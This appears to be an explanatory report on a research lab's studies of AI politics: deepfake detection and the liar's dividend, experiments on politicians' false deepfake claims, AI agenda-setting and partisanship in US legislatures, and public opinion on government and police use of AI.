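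In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company's detector on fakes that circulated online in 2024 and reported AUCs of 91.5% for images and 82.2% for video. The detector caught 24% of fake videos when its cutoff was set to flag only 1% of genuine ones. If 56 of every 1,000 videos were fake, about the share that the Canadian study found for images, the detector would flag about 13 fakes and 9 genuine videos, and miss 43 fakes. A politician who wanted to disown real footage could use any of those nine false flags as support.

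Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, objects to the direction of deepfake detection research. Of 389 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 that address a specific threat, 71% deal with face-swaps and talking-head videos of the kind used against public figures. Raza finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024, and notes that journalists and ordinary users, more than detection software, exposed the fakes that appeared. Meanwhile, fake intimate images and voice-clone scams caused large and growing harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

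Raza makes a strong case about where detection research should go next, but a weaker one that political fakes do little harm. The absence of a decisive fake would be expected if the harm is as diffuse as Walker and colleagues believe. That also makes their view hard to test, and a database of incidents can't resolve this. PDID is also poorly suited to studying the harms that worry Raza, since it leaves out sexual material and started without audio.

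### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined "liar's dividend" for the benefit a public figure gains by calling a true, damaging story fake. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, GRAIL's directors became interested in the politics of AI fakes in 2018, after the film-maker Jordan Peele released a deepfake of Barack Obama as a warning.

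The idea has a simple mathematical form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability that a voter should assign to a genuine recording being fake, after a detector has let it pass. By Bayes' rule,

chance that it is fake = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of such recordings that the voter believes to be fake, s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. Take the video detector above, with s at 24% and f at 1%. A voter who thinks 10% of recordings are fake should still give the liar about an 8% chance of telling the truth. If she thinks half are fake, the chance is 43%. The liar therefore gains more when people believe fakes are common, whether or not they are, and a weak detector does little to stop him.

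In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such claims help politicians. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, assigning politicians' replies at random. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans, and they list the details they later changed.

| Study | Date | Respondents | Scandal shown as | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
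| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, plain denial, uncertainty |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |

Each respondent learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was in office or running for it. The researchers invented the replies and told participants so at the end.

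One kind of reply sows uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can know what is real any more. In 2017, for example, Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. The other kind rallies supporters by blaming opponents. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony" and accused his enemies of trying to hijack a public ceremony.

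In pooled results from four studies, sowing uncertainty about written reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and rallying supporters against them raised it by 0.21. These are medium effects by the standards of political psychology, though small by Cohen's older benchmarks. In Study 1, the share of respondents who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

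The gains were less partisan than the theory predicted. Rallying also raised support by 0.17 among members of the other party, though it was expected to work mainly on the politician's own side. Independents were no more open to the uncertainty message than members of the politician's own party.

When the politician disputed a video, three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain. The exception was in Study 4, where rallying supporters produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more aware of deepfakes, or that the midterm elections just before the survey had strengthened party loyalty. The wording may also explain part of the difference between text and video. In the video version, the politician claimed that someone had made a deepfake, while in the text version he only had to call the story false, which is easier to believe.

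Trust in the media was no lower after the politician called the story fake than after silence. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press got the story right.

#### The comparison with an ordinary denial

In Study 3, claiming misinformation earned the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology did, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. The comparison with denial matters most for the theory, because politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed. If the dividend comes from public worry about fakes, a politician who invokes that worry should do better than one who simply denies the scandal.

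The experiment doesn't show that he does, but it doesn't rule it out either. The margin of error is about 0.09 either way, so the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.15. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that talk of fake news may have made every denial more believable, including plain ones. In that case the dividend would be real but wouldn't show up in this comparison. Researchers could test this by randomly telling some respondents that fakes are common and others that they are rare, then checking whether denials work better in the first group.

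The evidence on belief is also mixed. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant change in belief in the scandal. Study 5 used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words. The share who believed he did fell from 44% when he stayed silent to 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. That fits the theory, but some voters may also reward a politician for fighting back without believing him.

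### Whether video still protects against false denials

The last of these surveys dates from November 2022, before convincing AI video was easy to make. Politicians have kept making such claims. Cakiroglu and colleagues recount that in 2025 the US president called a White House video AI-generated after his staff had said it was real.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, argue that it was premature to conclude that deepfake claims are largely ineffective against video. They point out that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to respondents, and familiar material tends to seem truer. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring their words during a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a claim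 that the video was a deepfake or an apology.

Participants rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim than after an apology, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. Those in the deepfake-claim group were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. Trust in the media did not differ between the groups.

This is good evidence that people will doubt a genuine video, but it doesn't contradict the American result. Schiff and colleagues compared claiming that a video was a deepfake with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted something directly relevant to leadership, so the gap may reflect the harm done by confessing more than the benefit of lying. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis also suggests this, since belief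 that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap. Their participants were mostly students, and none could vote for either politician.

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a recording of himself and others was AI-generated, but investigations later showed that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the public trusted his tweet less than one containing an actual deepfake, and that it deceived fewer people. The comparison covers two tweets by different people, so many other factors could explain the difference.

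The evidence so far suggests that a genuine video still gave voters some protection against false deepfake claims in 2021 and 2022, but that by 2024 a politician could do better by falsely calling a video a deepfake than by confessing. Neither experiment measured whether such a claim now works better than saying nothing.

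## Research on AI policymaking, government use of AI and public opinion

Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for how some issues come to receive policymakers' attention while others do not. Three of the studies described below, on federal documents, tweets and state legislators, began as parts of Daniel Schiff's doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022). The journal articles came out after GRAIL was founded, but they use data from before then.

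### How AI reached the federal agenda

According to the political scientist John Kingdon, an issue reaches the agenda when people see a condition as a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the political mood is favourable. A "policy entrepreneur", such as a campaigner or an official, brings the three together. A focusing event, such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, can help.

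*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines which problems and solutions the US government had taken up. Schiff coded 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the government had collected on its AI.gov site. He also coded how the documents framed AI, meaning which aspects of it they emphasized. Fifty-nine framed AI as a source of economic innovation, 57 as an ethical matter and 37 as a contest between countries.

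Ethics was less prominent in the details of the documents. Nearly 96% of the focusing events in them concerned matters such as technical advances, military rivalry or industry's adoption of AI, and hardly any were scandals or protests. Schiff's codebook had five categories for the first group and two for the second, so an even spread across categories would have given 71%. For statistical indicators of a problem, which had the same five-to-two split of categories, the first group's share was 84%, closer to an even spread.

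Agencies also tended to turn ethical aims into economic ones. For example, they valued trustworthy AI because consumers would be more willing to use it. They called for public participation almost everywhere, but their concrete proposals mostly named experts from industry or government. Schiff suggests that officials preferred problems with an apparent technical fix, such as privacy, to problems like inequality, which are politically harder to solve. He coded the documents alone. Most came from the executive branch, so they show the priorities that agencies wanted to present but reveal little about lobbying or private meetings.

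### An experiment on state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to test what gets legislators' attention, emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and each type had two versions, one framing AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers measured engagement by link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance.

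Compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% in relative terms. If 5% of offices had engaged with the background message, about 6.4% would have engaged with the expert information and 6.7% with the stories. With around 2,450 offices per type of message, the margin of error on the difference between those last two figures would be about 1.4 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that stories work better than facts, though a modest advantage for either could have gone undetected.

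Ethical messages drew as much engagement as economic ones in both parties. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information are also harder to reach.

Stories may help on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five later randomised trials on substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Those researchers wrote only to legislators who had already shown an interest in the subject, and they compared information with and without a personal story, whereas the Schiffs compared stories with information.

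A click means only that somebody in the legislator's office, possibly an aide, was curious enough to open a link. The legislator may not have read the page, let alone been persuaded by it or sponsored a bill. Because the Schiffs assigned the messages at random, researchers could still compare the later AI bills and votes of the legislators in each group. But the difference in clicks was so small that any effect on bills would probably be too small to detect.

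### Whether Congress follows the public

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether attention to AI passes from the public to Congress. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He identified the innovation, ethics and competition frames in each set using keyword lists. He then used time-series models to estimate how much one group's weekly output rises with another's, after accounting for trends.

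| Frame | Rise in Congress's tweets when public tweets are one standard deviation higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A similar increase in Congress's tweets was associated with a rise of only about 2% in the public's. A second model, which tests whether one group's tweets predict another's in later weeks, gave similar results. Schiff concludes that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI in general and to innovation, but has no special influence on their attention to ethics. He also warns that the results don't prove cause, since a news event could prompt both groups to tweet at once.

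The evidence that Congress and the public move together is fairly good. The evidence for a contrast between innovation and ethics is much weaker, because the estimate for ethics is uncertain and the gap between 20.2% and 13.1% is well within the margin of error. The percentages are also open to question because they are based on an average of 6.66 congressional tweets a week. The total of 1,477 tweets over three years comes to about 9.5 a week, which would reduce the overall effect to about 16%. People who tweet with #AI also represent the public poorly, and only 5% of their tweets used the ethics frame.

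The share of Congress's AI tweets that framed AI as an ethical issue grew from almost nothing at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the share of the public's rose only to about 8%. Campaigners and researchers may have influenced the shift in Congress more than ordinary Twitter users did.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Between 2019 and 2022, US states considered more than 150 bills on AI, and some won broad support from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), try to explain this early agreement and why it might end. They combine four case studies of state laws with a survey of 129 legislative offices conducted after the email experiment.

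A partisan trigger is a feature of a debate that leads legislators to fall back on party positions. Jacobson and colleagues describe four: the definition of the problem, the policy tool, the groups that take part and the issue's policy field. For example, in 2019 Illinois passed a bipartisan bill requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. This time a small group of Republicans voted no. The debate had moved from privacy to racial bias, and from notifying applicants to reporting to the government.

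A policy subsystem is the established set of officials, interest groups, experts and ideas in a field such as education or policing. Subsystem shopping means attaching an issue to the subsystem with the most favourable politics. In 2021 a Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. A year later the state passed, with some Republican support, a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the second bill's supporters kept it out of the usual partisan fight over crime by combining policing with education.

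But the two Colorado bills differed in other ways. Six academics backed the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. No academics testified on the insurance bill, while ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for radical changes. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, and the votes alone don't show whether anyone planned the combination of schools and police for partisan reasons. All four cases became law, so the study would miss a trigger strong enough to stop a bill from passing.

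In the survey, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to lighter forms of oversight, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of offices replied, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. In a sample that small, a gap between the parties of less than about 18 percentage points could be due to chance. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is larger than that, but the parties may also differ on some questions where they appeared to agree.

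#### The argument in late 2026

Jacobson and colleagues expect more conflict as AI becomes a policy field of its own, lobbying becomes better organised and legislators move from disclosure to stricter rules. They already see signs of it in recent opinion data and national politics. At a 2025 summit in Paris, for instance, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

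Votes in Congress have followed party lines less closely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill. Around the time of that debate, Grossmann interviewed two political scientists in the podcast *Making AI policy*. Chinnu Parinandi finds that party alignments help explain which states adopt consumer protections and which adopt policies for economic development. Heonuk Ha, however, finds that Democrats in Congress have been more active on AI than Republicans and more positive about promoting it, so the parties do not divide simply into one that favors regulation and one that favors innovation.

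A 2026 executive order on "covered frontier models" fits the theory better. The order came from the same Republican administration, yet it asks participating developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners. In the 2026 paper's terms, the order is a soft policy tool in national security, where Republicans have long accepted a strong role for government. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards for choosing these models and decides which models meet them.

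A president can issue an executive order without votes from the other party, so such orders don't show whether the parties still agree on AI. Roll-call votes on AI bills since 2022, including bills that failed, would be better evidence, and AGORA could supply the text of many of the federal bills. For now, the theory seems more useful for explaining why a particular proposal divides legislators than for predicting a lasting split between the parties.

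### AI in public agencies

The directors began studying how citizens judge government AI before they founded the lab. They started from "public value failure", an idea from the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman. An agency can be efficient and still fail to provide something citizens expect of government, such as fair treatment. For example, a child welfare office might save money by using software to sort reports of neglect, but fail on transparency because parents can't find out why the software flagged their family.

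*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, 2021) tested how people react when government AI systems fail on fairness, transparency or human responsiveness. The preregistered survey experiment used examples from child welfare and criminal justice, with 1,460 American adults taking part. Respondents judged the government substantially more harshly when a system was unfair or lacked transparency, in both policy areas and across political ideologies.

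Other researchers have found that transparency, and even how well a system performs, matters less to the public than theory suggests. The findings may be compatible, since people may punish a specific failure they read about without giving a system much credit for transparency alone.

#### The policing experiment

A later experiment varied the agency as well as the use of AI. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, appeared online in October 2023 and in an issue of *Public Administration Review* in 2025. It reports a survey of 4,200 American adults, conducted with the polling organisation Data for Progress. Each respondent read one of eight descriptions of police AI, which combined three features at random.

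| Feature | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the public | Local sheriff or FBI | Clear preference for the sheriff |
| Target of the AI | Predictive policing of the public, or review of cases for officer misconduct | No overall difference; some differences by party and race |
| Capacity | Whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the tool | No detectable effect |

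Respondents then reported whether they supported the tool, trusted the agency to use it responsibly, would pay more tax for it and would share personal data to improve it. The preference for the sheriff extended even to paying more tax and sharing data.

Schiff and colleagues had expected this preference, reasoning that local officers know their communities and have closer ties to residents. They also mention contrary evidence that Americans have tended to prefer state and federal regulation of drones to local control. However, the FBI has its own reputation and political enemies, so the experiment can't separate a liking for local control from a dislike of the FBI. Comparing a sheriff with a state police force would help.

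The wording about capacity had no detectable effect. With about 2,100 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.06 standard deviations, so any average effect was small at most. Respondents may have skimmed over the wording, or they may assume that any police force with a new tool can use it. Either way, a department without trained staff can't rely on public opinion as a warning against buying software it will use badly.

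Democrats supported both uses of police AI more than Republicans did. There were modest signs that Democrats preferred the monitoring of officers and Republicans preferred predictive policing, and some evidence that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing. By contrast, 51% of Democratic legislators in the 2021–22 survey thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 18% of Republican legislators. The questions were different and the legislators were few, but Democratic politicians who have doubts about police AI may be wrong to assume that their voters share them.

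These experiments measure opinion rather than what agencies do. GRAIL also co-leads the Survey of AI in Local Government. Its directors and their colleagues are building a dataset on the AI that US police departments use and how those departments account for it.

### Public opinion

Survey results on AI depend heavily on the question asked. In the legislator survey, 96% supported the "careful management" of AI, but most Republicans did not want formal regulation.

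AI SHARE, the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange, should make such differences easier to spot. It brings together survey questions, codebooks and notes on methods so that researchers can repeat a question in another country or year. Jacobson and colleagues similarly took many of their questions for legislators from a survey of the public and experts that Daniel Schiff had co-written. Schiff lists AI SHARE as a 2025 dataset, but the hub is still under development.

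Four of the seven people behind AI SHARE, including both directors, also worked on *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a working paper that reviews research on public opinion and whose first author is Noemi Dreksler. The same group published a piece with Brookings that year on the review's implications for governance. Jacobson and colleagues cite the review as evidence of growing partisan divides over AI governance. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how closely older and newer survey questions match, which is the problem AI SHARE is meant to solve.

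GRAIL has not yet published results on whether ethics commitments and audits raise public trust in AI. Its members presented work on this question, "Certifying Trust", at a conference in Chicago in 2025, but Schiff lists no article based on it. He did co-write a 2025 journal article on AI ethics auditing, but it covers the emergence of the practice rather than the public's reaction to it. The policing experiment gives some reason to doubt that audits raise trust, because people who overlook an agency's competence might also overlook an auditor's certificate. In 2026, Schiff and a colleague gave a conference talk on another survey experiment, about whether AI literacy leads people to take part in AI policy.

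The lab's 2025 National Science Foundation grant funds research on how job forecasts affect what policymakers, managers and workers believe and do. GRAIL's partners in the project, called FAIRWORK, include researchers at the National University of Singapore. The project is still under development and should produce open data and a tool for comparing forecasts. A forecast can also affect its own accuracy. If a prediction of heavy job losses persuades workers to retrain early, fewer may lose their jobs than predicted.
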